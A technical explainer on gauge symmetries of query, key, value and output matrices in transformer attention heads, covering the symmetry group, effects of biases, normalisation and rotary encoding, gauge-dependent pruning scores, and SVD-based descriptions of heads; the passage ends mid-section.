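# Gauge symmetry and factorisation of the query and key matrices in attention heads

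## How an attention head chooses tokens and moves information

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers. Their distinctive component is the attention head, which compares tokens with one another and copies information from some of them to others. It compares them using two matrices of learned numbers, a query matrix and a key matrix. Only the product of the two affects the result, so infinitely many pairs of matrices give exactly the same head. Physicists call this kind of freedom to change a description without changing anything observable a gauge symmetry, and some machine learning researchers have adopted the term. The freedom complicates mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs, because features of the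 individual matrices may depend on which pair training happened to produce and not on what the head computes.

### From the residual stream to the attention weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. The model keeps a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, d is 768. The vector starts as a fixed embedding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Layers "read" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector.

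A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

Each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q, the key matrix W_K and the value matrix W_V have d_h rows and d columns, so they turn a residual vector of length d into a much shorter vector of length d_h, the head dimension, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The output matrix W_O has d rows and d_h columns and turns a short vector back into a long one. Let x stand for the residual vector of the token that attends, and y for that of a token it might attend to. The head computes a query W_Q x and a key W_K y, takes their dot product, and divides by the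 square root of the head dimension. The result is the attention score:

score(x, y) = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) / √d_h = x^T W_Q^T W_K y / √d_h

The divisor keeps the scores from growing too large. If the 64 coordinates of a query and of a key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance 64. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small.

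The softmax then turns the scores for one attending token into weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three scores would not change the weights, so the weight a token receives depends on how its score compares with the others. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) list this as one limitation of their method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, because explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to the others.

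A language model would not learn to predict the next token if it could see that token during training. The head therefore applies a causal mask, which replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity before the softmax. Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, these positions get zero attention weight. After the softmax, the head computes a value W_V y for each unmasked token, averages these values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the product to the residual vector of the attending token.

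### Two products in place of four matrices

W_Q and W_K affect the head's output only through the QK matrix, B = W_Q^T W_K, and W_V and W_O affect it only through the OV matrix, W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues built their account of attention on this observation. Both matrices are d × d. The head adds to x the sum, over all permitted tokens y, of the attention weight on y times W_O W_V y.

The regrouping separates how the head chooses tokens, which depends on B, from what information it moves from them, which depends on the OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues support this separation with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model that has attention layers but no MLPs, then running it again with every attention weight frozen at its value from the first run. In the second run, the model's output is a linear function of its input tokens (leaving aside the normalisation discussed below),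 so all the remaining complexity is in how the weights were computed. In practice, models use the thin factors because multiplying by the large products is far slower, but there is no particular reason why the factors should also make the head easier to understand.

B determines the scores, with some qualifications. Many models add a constant vector, called a bias, to queries and keys, but one can absorb it into the weights by giving the residual stream an extra coordinate that always equals one. Most models also normalise each residual vector before it enters a head, and this step can be merged into the neighbouring weights except for a scale factor that varies from token to token. Position can be a more serious complication. The original transformer added a position vector to each embedding, but the widely used rotary position encoding makes the comparison itself depend on the distance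 between two tokens, so a single B no longer describes the head at every distance.

Mathematicians call the function that takes x and y to x^T B y a bilinear form. "Bilinear" means linear in each argument while the other stays fixed: doubling x doubles the result, and if x is a sum of two vectors the result is the sum of the results for each. Suppose x = x_1 + x_2 and y = y_1 + y_2. Then

x^T B y = x_1^T B y_1 + x_1^T B y_2 + x_2^T B y_1 + x_2^T B y_2

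Because the score is bilinear, splitting the residual vectors into sums of parts also splits the score into a sum of parts, and much of the later work relies on this. A bilinear form need not be symmetric, so x^T B y generally differs from y^T B x. For example, a head could give a high score when a pronoun attends to a name and a low score when the same two vectors swap roles.

### Rank and singular vectors

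The QK matrix B of a head in GPT-2 small has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but its two factors together hold only 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 numbers. To compute B y, the head first reduces y to the 64 numbers of W_K y and then expands these to 768 numbers with W_Q^T. The result can vary in at most 64 independent directions, so the rank of B, which is the number of such directions, is at most 64. At least 704 of the 768 dimensions on the key side therefore have no effect on this head's scores, and the same holds on the query side, usually for a different set of directions. Heads work in small subspaces of the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can easily avoid affecting each other's information.

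The singular value decomposition (SVD) displays these directions explicitly. It writes B as a sum of r terms, where r is the rank:

B = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + … + σ_r u_r v_r^T

The left singular vectors u_i have length one and are orthogonal (at right angles) to one another, and so are the right singular vectors v_i. The singular values σ_i are positive, and by convention the largest comes first; any further ones, up to the size of the matrix, are zero. Putting the sum into the score, before the division by √d_h, gives

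x^T B y = σ_1 (u_1 · x)(v_1 · y) + … + σ_r (u_r · x)(v_r · y)

Each term is the product of σ_i, the amount of u_i in the attending token, and the amount of v_i in the attended token. The OV matrix can be decomposed in the same way. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image and text model CLIP, describes each pair of singular vectors of the OV matrix as a direction that the head reads from the stream and a direction that it writes back, with the singular value as the strength of the connection.

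### Features, superposition and two standard examples

Researchers study directions because they think models store meanings in them. A feature is a property of a token that the model represents, such as "this is a first name" or "the previous token was *Aunt*". Definitions vary; Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, require a feature's representation to be consistent in geometry and meaning and to have some function in the model. In the simplest case, this representation is one direction in the residual stream, and a token's residual vector is the sum of its features' directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. The paper cites considerable evidence for this picture, known as the linear representation hypothesis, though finding the right sum for a given vector is still an unsolved problem.

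One obstacle is that a model may well have more features to record than its space has orthogonal directions. A space of 768 dimensions holds only 768 mutually orthogonal directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons of the earlier MLP layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about a hundred to one. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not all orthogonal. This causes interference, since a token that has one feature will also seem to have a little of others. Franco and colleagues reproduced superposition by training a small network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. The network assigned two features to each dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Singular vectors are always orthogonal within each set, so they cannot match every feature in such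 an arrangement.

Two model behaviours will recur as test cases. The first comes from the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came after it. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and makes "Sally" a likelier continuation. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in two-layer models, where they depend on a first-layer head that records at each position which token came before, an example of head composition. The induction heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they don't rely only on which words tend to go together. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes looser versions in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, including a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the words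 rhyme.

The other test case is the indirect object identification (IOI) task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has not been repeated. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads by replacing internal values with those from sentences about three unrelated people. Some of these heads, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Others change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of their examples. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model in its own run, so success rates on this task are hard to compare across papers without checking the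 prompts and the scoring.

### Why the split of B is a choice

B is a table of 589,824 numbers, which explains little by itself. An interpreter would rather write it as a short sum in which each term pairs a property of the attending token with a property of the attended one. The dot product of the query and key is already a sum of 64 terms, one per coordinate, but the individual coordinates have no meaning. For example, in a head with d_h = 2, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a dot product of 5, to which the first coordinate contributes 3 and the second 2. If both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, the dot product is still 5, but the first coordinate contributes −1 and the second 6. A model with this rotation built into its query and key matrices would behave identically on every text, but an interpreter who assigned meaning to the coordinates would explain its behaviour differently.

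Elhage and colleagues express this by saying that queries, keys and values have no privileged basis. MLP neurons differ because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Rotations are a special case of a more general freedom. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) states that, for any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q by M^(-T) W_Q and W_K by M W_K leaves B unchanged. This replacement is therefore a gauge transformation in the sense of *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024), a change of weights that alters no prediction on any input.

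The choice of how to split B has to rest on something other than the coordinates, and researchers have proposed four approaches. Franco and colleagues, following several earlier groups, treat the singular vectors of B as candidate features. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, separates B into a symmetric part, which gives two vectors the same score in either order, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign when the vectors are swapped. Kamath and colleagues leave B whole and split the residual vectors into features extracted by a separately trained network. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features miss. Others would change the model itself. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) argues that the query matrix may be dispensable, and *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers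 via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) sketches an idealised attention whose weights depend only on quantities that rotations leave unchanged.

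## Which changes to the query and key weights leave a head unchanged

Let M be any invertible matrix with d_h rows and d_h columns. Multiplying every key by M generally changes a head's scores, but multiplying every query by M^(-T), the inverse of M's transpose, changes them back. Transposing a product reverses the order of its factors, and the transpose of M^(-T) is M^(-1), so

(M^(-T) W_Q)^T (M W_K) = W_Q^T M^(-1) M W_K = W_Q^T W_K = B

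Choosing M means choosing coordinates for the small space in which the head compares queries with keys. If M is a rotation, M^(-T) equals M, so queries and keys rotate in the same way. Other choices of M change queries and keys differently. For example, if M doubles every key, M^(-T) halves every query.

### A worked example and its converse

A head with d = d_h = 2 is small enough to work by hand. Let W_Q be the identity matrix and W_K the diagonal matrix diag(3, 1), so that B is also diag(3, 1). Take M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], where the inner brackets are the rows. Its inverse is [[1, −1], [0, 1]], so M^(-T) is [[1, 0], [−1, 1]], and the new weights are

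M^(-T) W_Q = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]]

M W_K = [[3, 1], [0, 1]]

Both matrices have changed, but the transpose of the first times the second is

[[1, −1], [0, 1]] · [[3, 1], [0, 1]] = [[3, 1 − 1], [0, 1]] = diag(3, 1)

For the tokens x = (1, 2) and y = (1, 1), the query changes from (1, 2) to (1, 1) and the key from (3, 1) to (4, 1). The dot product is 5 both times, but the first coordinate's contribution rises from 3 to 4. Unlike a rotation, this M also changes lengths. The query's length falls from √5 to √2 and the key's rises from √10 to √17.

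If B has the full rank d_h, the only pairs of matrices that give the same B are M^(-T) W_Q and M W_K, with M invertible. Suppose W_Q'^T W_K' = W_Q^T W_K = B. The rows of W_K and the rows of W_K' both span the row space of B, so exactly one invertible M satisfies W_K' = M W_K. Substituting M W_K for W_K' and cancelling W_K gives W_Q' = M^(-T) W_Q. If B has lower rank, other pairs also give the same B. For instance, if the second row of W_Q is zero, the second query coordinate is always zero, so the second row of W_K can be anything.

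The value and output matrices have a similar freedom. For any invertible N, replacing W_V by N W_V and W_O by W_O N^(-1) leaves the OV matrix W_O W_V unchanged, so the head's output is unchanged too. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this freedom and one more, reordering the heads of a layer, which has no effect because their outputs are added. The heads have only finitely many orders, while M and N can vary continuously and independently of each other.

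### The complete symmetry group

These changes form a mathematical group because applying two in succession gives another change of the same kind, and each has an inverse. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* derived the freedoms M and N in 2024 but left open whether transformers have others.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, answer that question for standard multi-head attention. Write GL(n) for the group of invertible n × n matrices and S_h for the group of orderings of h heads. For a layer whose values have the same dimension as its queries, their theorem gives the group as

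G = (GL(d_h)^h × GL(d_h)^h) ⋊ S_h

This is one M and one N for each head, plus the freedom to reorder the heads. The sign ⋊ means that reordering the heads also reorders their matrices. The theorem requires all the weight matrices to have full rank, which excludes the extra freedom in the example with a zero row. It also requires what Wang and Wang call head-wise attention controllability, which broadly means that one can vary the heads' attention patterns separately by changing the input. A condition like this is necessary because two heads with the same B would always attend to the same tokens. Only the sum of their OV matrices would then matter, so one could move part of one head's OV matrix to the other without changing what the model computes.

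Their proof first finds all the infinitesimal symmetries, meaning the directions in which an arbitrarily small change of weights leaves the function unchanged. It then shows that two equivalent layers must produce the same attention weights, up to the order of the heads, and finally that the query-key changes and the value-output changes are independent of each other.

An earlier proof helps explain the second part, which is the least obvious. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that if the heads of a layer all have different QK matrices and the layer's output is zero on every input, then every OV matrix in it is zero. Subtracting one layer from another that computes the same function gives a layer with twice as many heads and an output of zero. Its OV matrices have full rank, so they are not zero, and its QK matrices therefore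 cannot all be different. Each head of the first layer must share its QK matrix with a head of the second, and for the outputs to cancel, the two heads must also have the same OV matrix. The converse argument above then gives M and N.

Tran and colleagues work without a causal mask, but their conclusion also holds for masked attention. This is because the last token of a masked sequence can attend to every token, and without position information any token could have been the last.

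Wang and Wang also tested the group on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Changes that belong to the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, which checks the algebra, and changes outside it produced large errors. They tried only some of the changes outside the group, so the claim of completeness depends on the proof.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads with d_h = 64, so each M has 64² = 4,096 free entries, or 589,824 across all heads. N adds the same number, bringing the group's dimension to 1,179,648. This agrees with the "over 1.1 million redundant dimensions" that Wang and Wang report for a standard transformer with 110 million parameters, about 1% of the model. A companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026), reports that the group acts freely on typical weights, meaning that every change except the identity moves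 them, so no dimension is counted twice. As a further check, a head's query and key matrices contain 98,304 numbers, and subtracting 4,096 leaves 94,208, exactly the number needed to specify a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 64.

*Transformer models are gauge invariant* gives a larger figure for GPT-2, 1,473,409. The extra 293,761 comes from rotating the whole residual stream, with matching changes to the token vectors at the start and end of the model and to every layer between them. This rotation must be the same throughout the model because each layer adds its output to the same stream. It is a freedom of the whole network, not of any one head. The group that Wang and Wang give for a full model is a product of one group per layer and does not include this rotation.

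### Biases, shared keys and normalisation

Many models depart from the plain head of the theorem. GPT-2 itself adds a bias vector to each query and key, and its scores (before the division by √d_h) have four terms:

(W_Q x + b_Q) · (W_K y + b_K) = x^T B y + b_Q^T W_K y + x^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

*Multi-Head Attention* (2020) points out that the last two terms do not depend on y. For a given attending token, they add the same amount to every score, which the softmax cancels. The key bias therefore has no effect and can take any value. The query bias does matter, because the second term raises the scores of some tokens no matter which token is attending. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) reaches the same conclusions about both biases and also treats the value bias. Because attention weights sum to one, the value bias adds the same vector to every average. If the model has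 an output bias, changing it can offset any change in the value bias.

In GPT-2 small, the key biases and the value biases each add 9,216 redundant dimensions. Applying M to the weights also requires replacing the bias b_Q with M^(-T) b_Q and the bias b_K with M b_K (*Architecture Before the Formula*, 2026).

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) notes that weights can act as a bias if the residual stream contains a constant direction. If every token has the same component along a direction u, adding a multiple of u to a row of W_K shifts every key by the same vector, as a key bias would. This changes B but not the attention weights, because the same cancellation applies. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* acknowledges that its measure, computed from B, is sensitive to such shifts. According to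 the paper, weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, should keep them small. So although B is invariant under every M, a head's behaviour need not determine B completely.

Normalising the residual stream before it enters the head does not interfere with M, because M acts only on the queries and keys computed afterwards. Wang and Wang state that the symmetries hold with LayerNorm, the normalisation used in GPT-2. In *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, Karbevski and Mijoski (2026) likewise find one free invertible matrix per head in the full model, without simplifying assumptions.

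LayerNorm allows some additional changes. It subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates, so they sum to zero (once the learned scale and shift that follow have been merged into the neighbouring weights and biases). Adding the same number to every entry in a row of W_Q, W_K or W_V therefore has no effect on the head. The group in Wang and Wang's theorem contains no additive changes, so it omits both these and the ones for biases. It is safest to read "complete" as applying to the weight matrices of a head whose input can be any vector.

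Grouped-query attention has a smaller symmetry group because, to save memory, several heads share a key matrix and a value matrix while keeping their own query matrices. Applying M to the shared keys requires applying M^(-T) to the queries of every head that uses them, so a layer with 32 query heads and 8 key matrices has 8 free choices of M instead of 32. Wang and Wang name LLaMA and Qwen among the architectures they treat, and some models in both families share keys. For those models, the theorem's formula needs one M per key matrix instead of one per head.

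Normalising the queries and keys themselves is a greater change. Karbevski and Mijoski observe that numerous state-of-the-art models do this. In the simplest version the head divides each query and key by its length:

score(x, y) = (W_Q x · W_K y) / (|W_Q x| |W_K y|)

Doubling x no longer changes the score, so the score is no longer bilinear and no matrix B can produce it. A shear like the M in the worked example changes the lengths of different keys by different factors, so it changes the scores. The only changes that still preserve the scores are rotations and reflections of the head's space and separate positive rescalings of W_Q and W_K, which no longer need to cancel. For d_h = 64, these changes have 2,018 dimensions, down from 4,096.

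Models often then multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned scale. If these scales differ, a rotation would mix coordinates that are weighted differently, so the only rotations and reflections that leave the head unchanged are sign flips and reorderings of the coordinates. For heads of either kind, the theorem's group includes changes that alter the head.

### The group that rotary position encoding leaves

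Adding a position vector to each token's embedding, as the original transformer does, changes the input to the head but not the way the head compares its inputs. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, confirm that the group stays the same for the original sine-and-cosine vectors. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) acts inside the comparison. It splits the d_h coordinates into pairs and, for a token at position m, rotates pair number i by the angle m φ_i, with a different frequency φ_i for each pair. Let R_m be the matrix that performs all these rotations. The dot product of a query at position m with a key at position n is then

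(R_m W_Q x) · (R_n W_K y) = x^T W_Q^T R_(n−m) W_K y

because undoing a rotation by m and applying one by n is the same as rotating by n − m. The rotation stands between W_Q^T and W_K, where M^(-1) and M used to meet and cancel. After a gauge transformation the middle of the expression is M^(-1) R_(n−m) M. If the matrices have full rank, the scores stay the same only if this equals R_(n−m) at every distance, or in other words if M commutes with every rotation:

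R_(n−m) M = M R_(n−m)

The M of the worked example fails this test. A quarter turn takes the example's original key (3, 1) to (−1, 3), whose dot product with the query (1, 2) is 5. It takes the transformed key (4, 1) to (−1, 4), whose dot product with the transformed query (1, 1) is 3. The two sets of weights give the same scores at distance zero but not at other distances.

To find which M pass, cut M into 2 × 2 blocks, each of which carries one coordinate pair into another or into itself. Any 2 × 2 matrix is the sum of a scaled rotation and a scaled reflection. Rotations of the plane commute with each other, so a scaled rotation that carries pair j into pair i satisfies the condition only if the two pairs turn at the same rate. A reflection reverses the direction of turning, so a scaled reflection satisfies it only if they turn at opposite rates. RoPE's frequencies are all different and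 all lie between 0 and 1 radian per position, so neither can happen between two different pairs. Within a single pair, the rotation part survives and the reflection part does not. M therefore consists of one block per pair, of the form

[[a, −b], [b, a]], with a and b not both zero

which is a rotation combined with a positive scale. Such a block behaves exactly like multiplication by the complex number a + bi, and for this reason both Tran and colleagues and Wang and Wang write the remaining group as d_h/2 copies of the non-zero complex numbers. On the query side, M^(-T) rotates the pair by the same angle and divides by the scale.

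With d_h = 128, a common size in current models, a head has 64 coordinate pairs with two real parameters each. RoPE therefore reduces the head's query-key freedom from 128² = 16,384 dimensions to 128. The value-output freedom still has 16,384 dimensions because RoPE does not rotate values. If a model rotates only some of the coordinates, the unrotated ones keep their full freedom among themselves.

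RoPE also stops the softmax from cancelling the key bias b_K, because the bias's contribution to a score now depends on how far away the attended token is, and so varies along the row.

Tran and colleagues conclude that heads with RoPE can represent more functions, and suggest that this is one reason RoPE is popular. The gain is modest. In a model with d = 4,096, the space of a head's query and key weights has 1,048,576 dimensions, and about 1.6% of them affect the head only with RoPE.

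### Evidence that depends on the choice of weights

Anything that changes under a gauge transformation is not, on its own, evidence about what a head computes. Single query coordinates are the clearest example, as we saw with the 45-degree rotation. For a general M, the first row of M^(-T) can be any non-zero vector, so in a plain head the first query coordinate can become any non-zero linear combination of the original coordinates. RoPE rotates each pair of coordinates at its own rate, which distinguishes the pairs from one another but not the two coordinates within a pair. Learned scales on normalised queries and keys can single out individual coordinates.

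The size of W_Q also does not indicate how important a head is, because multiplying W_Q by 10 and dividing W_K by 10 leaves every score unchanged, with or without RoPE. If we compare only balanced factors, which split B equally between the two matrices, the size of W_Q reflects B rather than anything specific to queries.

Comparing the weights of two models entry by entry can also mislead. Setting M to minus the identity flips the sign of both matrices and gives an equivalent head, but averaging the two heads makes all the query and key weights zero, so the averaged head attends equally to every token. Tran and colleagues therefore align two trained models using the symmetry group before testing whether the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights.

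Gradients are a subtler case. A gradient measures how much the model's loss, its error on some data, would change if one changed a weight slightly. Engineers use the size of gradients to decide which heads matter and which they can prune, that is, remove. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, examines what happens to these rankings under the rescaling just described. If c W_Q and W_K / c replace the original matrices, the gradient for the queries shrinks by a factor of c and the gradient for the keys grows by c. A score that combines the two has the form

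S(c)² = |g_Q|² / c² + c² |g_K|²

where g_Q and g_K are the original gradients. This has a minimum but no maximum. Every head has its own c, so one can leave the first head alone, raise the second above it, raise the third above the second, and continue. Kim proves in this way that, as long as the gradients are not zero, equivalent weights can produce any ranking of the heads whatever.

Kim then rescaled trained models, checked that their predictions had not changed, and computed the rankings again. In 66 tests on single layers of text classifiers, the two rankings typically agreed on only one of the three most important heads. Kim also used each ranking to remove the lowest-scoring 15% of heads across a whole model. The most extreme result came from a version of the language model ELECTRA that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Kim removed 22 heads with each ranking, and the two sets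 differed in four heads. The model classified 50.92% of reviews correctly, close to chance, when pruned with the ranking from the original weights, and 94.84% when pruned with the ranking from the rescaled weights.

Kim chose the rescalings that produced these effects, and that gap is the largest in 14 tests. The eight public models Kim examined were already close to balanced, needing scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Milder rescalings changed the rankings less. In 324 tests on another sentiment classifier, the rankings shared 79% of their top three heads on average, compared with 51% under aggressive rescalings. The problem still matters in practice, because some compression methods rescale weights in equivalent ways before anyone computes a gradient. On a paraphrase task, even a mild rescaling of the value and output matrices led to pruned models whose accuracy differed by almost 18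 percentage points.

Ranking heads by the effect of switching each one off avoids the difficulty because it depends only on what the model computes. It gave the same top three heads in all 66 tests. Balancing the norms of the paired matrices before taking gradients gave equally consistent results, though it corrects only for rescaling and not for a general M. Kim also derives a gradient score that no invertible M can alter. An invariant score is not necessarily a good guide to pruning. With balanced weights, both versions of each model lost the same heads in all 14 whole-model tests, but Kim cautions that removing those heads can still harm accuracy.

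## Describing a head by the singular vectors of its QK matrix

No gauge transformation changes B, so a description computed from B alone cannot depend on how training happened to factor B into query and key matrices. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a practical version of this argument in *SVD-Attention*. Existing methods for compressing trained models simplify W_Q and W_K separately, but the softmax acts on scores computed from their product, and approximating each factor well does not guarantee a good approximation of the product. *SVD-Attention* therefore decomposes B itself with the SVD, which splits x^T B y into terms of the form σ_i (u_i · x)(v_i · y).

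Each term acts as a separate matching rule. The vector v_i represents a property of the attended token, u_i picks out the attending tokens for which that property matters, and σ_i scales the match's contribution to the attention score. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare the two vectors to a key and a lock, because the term contributes only if each token has a component along its corresponding vector. Two negative components also give a positive product, so one term can encode two rules. For example, a term that matches plural verbs with plural nouns might also match singular verbs with singular nouns when both components are negative.

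The terms are independent in that adding a multiple of u_1 to x changes only the first term, because the vectors u_i are orthogonal to one another. The same holds for v_1 and y. The terms are in decreasing order of singular value, and the largest value of x^T B y for vectors of length one is σ_1, reached when x = u_1 and y = v_1. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping only the first k terms gives the closest rank-k approximation to B. Supporters of this view therefore see the SVD as a way to turn a hard-to-interpret matrix into at most d_h separate rules without running the model on any text.

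### From word pairs to singular vectors

Researchers read B directly before they applied the SVD to it. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (September 2022), Dar, Geva and colleagues multiplied B on both sides by the model's embedding matrix. This gives a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary item, in which each entry estimates how strongly one item attends to another. GPT-2 has about 50,000 vocabulary items, so its table has about 2.5 billion entries. Dar and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring pairs for a few hand-picked heads of GPT-2 medium.

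That table depends on the head only through B, so it is gauge-invariant. But Dar and colleagues also split B into what they call subheads, each of which pairs a row of W_Q with the corresponding row of W_K, and these do depend on the choice of weights. The earlier example with B = diag(3, 1) makes this easy to check. With W_Q equal to the identity and W_K to diag(3, 1), the two subheads contribute

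[[3, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

After the shear M they contribute

[[3, 1], [0, 0]] and [[0, −1], [0, 1]]

Both pairs sum to diag(3, 1), but in the second pair, the first subhead also responds to the attended token's second coordinate, and the other subhead subtracts this response. An interpreter would describe the same head with a different set of rules depending on the pair used. The SVD gives the first pair whichever weights one starts from.

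Later in 2022, researchers described in a forum post how they had applied the SVD to GPT-2's OV and MLP matrices. When they translated the singular vectors into vocabulary items, many gave coherent lists of words, such as words about fire. They had much less success with QK matrices, and suspected this was because attention often follows syntax, which a list of related words would not reveal. More recent work on QK matrices mostly looks at how the singular vectors respond to tokens in running text.

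### Query and key matrices built from the SVD

The SVD also fixes the gauge, because it singles out one pair of query and key matrices. Let U and V be the matrices whose columns are the vectors u_i and v_i, and S the diagonal matrix of singular values, so that B = U S V^T. Suppose that B has the full rank d_h, and set

W_Q = S^(1/2) U^T and W_K = S^(1/2) V^T

The product W_Q^T W_K is U S^(1/2) S^(1/2) V^T, which is B. The columns of U are orthonormal, so U^T U is the identity, and likewise for V. It follows that

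W_Q W_Q^T = S^(1/2) U^T U S^(1/2) = S

W_K W_K^T = S^(1/2) V^T V S^(1/2) = S

The two factors are therefore balanced. Coordinate i of the query is √σ_i (u_i · x) and coordinate i of the key is √σ_i (v_i · y), so coordinate i contributes σ_i (u_i · x)(v_i · y) to the dot product, which is the i-th term of the SVD applied to x and y.

For B = diag(3, 1), the singular values are 3 and 1, and both sets of singular vectors are the coordinate axes. Both factors become diag(√3, 1). The original pair was not balanced, because W_Q W_Q^T was the identity and W_K W_K^T was diag(9, 1). For the tokens x = (1, 2) and y = (1, 1), the new query is (√3, 2) and the new key is (√3, 1). Their dot product is still 5, with 3 from the first coordinate and 2 from the second.

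Balance alone does not determine the factors completely. Suppose that W_Q and W_K are balanced, and write G for the common value of W_Q W_Q^T and W_K W_K^T. If the pair is still balanced after a gauge transformation M, then

M^(-T) G M^(-1) = M G M^T

Multiplying by M^T on the left and by M on the right, and writing P for M^T M, turns this into G = P G P. Consequently

(G^(1/2) P G^(1/2))² = G^(1/2) P G P G^(1/2) = G²

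Both G and G^(1/2) P G^(1/2) are positive definite, and a positive definite matrix has only one positive definite square root, so the two must be equal. P is therefore the identity, and M is a rotation or reflection. This means balanced factors are unique up to rotations and reflections of the head's small space. They also have the smallest combined sum of squared entries of any pair with product B, so weight decay pushes training towards them.

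The SVD removes most of the remaining freedom by requiring G to be diagonal, with its entries in decreasing order. For d_h = 64, balance imposes 2,080 conditions on the 4,096 entries of M, and making G diagonal imposes the other 2,016. If the singular values are all different, the only changes left are sign flips, which replace u_i and v_i with −u_i and −v_i together. A flip doesn't change the term, so which end of a singular vector counts as positive is arbitrary.

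When two singular values are exactly equal, there is more freedom in the choice of singular vectors. Suppose B = diag(3, 3). For the same x and y, the coordinate axes give terms of 3 and 6. Rotating both sets of singular vectors by 45 degrees gives an equally valid SVD of B, but the terms become 9 and 0. Only their sum is the same in every SVD. Exact ties are unlikely in trained weights, but near-ties make the individual vectors sensitive to small changes in B.

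### Computing the SVD without forming B

Sanyal and colleagues multiply out the full d × d matrix and decompose it. There is a cheaper route that gives the same answer. A thin QR factorisation writes a tall matrix as one with orthonormal columns times a small triangular one:

W_Q^T = Q_1 R_1 and W_K^T = Q_2 R_2

Here Q_1 and Q_2 are d × d_h, while R_1 and R_2 are d_h × d_h. Then B = Q_1 (R_1 R_2^T) Q_2^T, so we need only the SVD of the small matrix R_1 R_2^T. If that SVD is U' S V'^T, the singular vectors of B are the columns of Q_1 U' and Q_2 V', and S contains the non-zero singular values of B. The work grows with d × d_h² instead of d³. This reduces the work per head by a factor of roughly 144 for GPT-2 small, and roughly a thousand for a model with d = 4,096 and d_h = 128.

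The singular values alone are easier still. Their squares are the eigenvalues of the d_h × d_h matrix (W_Q W_Q^T)(W_K W_K^T). For the sheared pair in the example this is

[[1, −1], [−1, 2]] · [[10, 1], [1, 1]] = [[9, 0], [−8, 1]]

The eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the singular values are 3 and 1, as expected. Squaring loses precision for very small singular values, so the QR method is safer when those matter.

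### How many of the terms matter

If the SVD separates a head into meaningful rules, a given task might need only a few of them. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks. The first is the IOI task, the second asks for a year later than one already mentioned ("The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13"), and the third asks for the right pronoun ("So David is a really great friend, isn't").

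They took the SVD of every head's QK and OV matrices and of the MLP weights, and multiplied each singular value by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask. Training adjusted only the masks, aiming to reproduce the original model's predictions while keeping the masks' total size small, so a mask stayed large only if its direction helped. They replaced whatever a mask removed from the OV and MLP matrices with the corresponding values from an altered prompt, but dropped what it removed from the QK matrices without replacing it.

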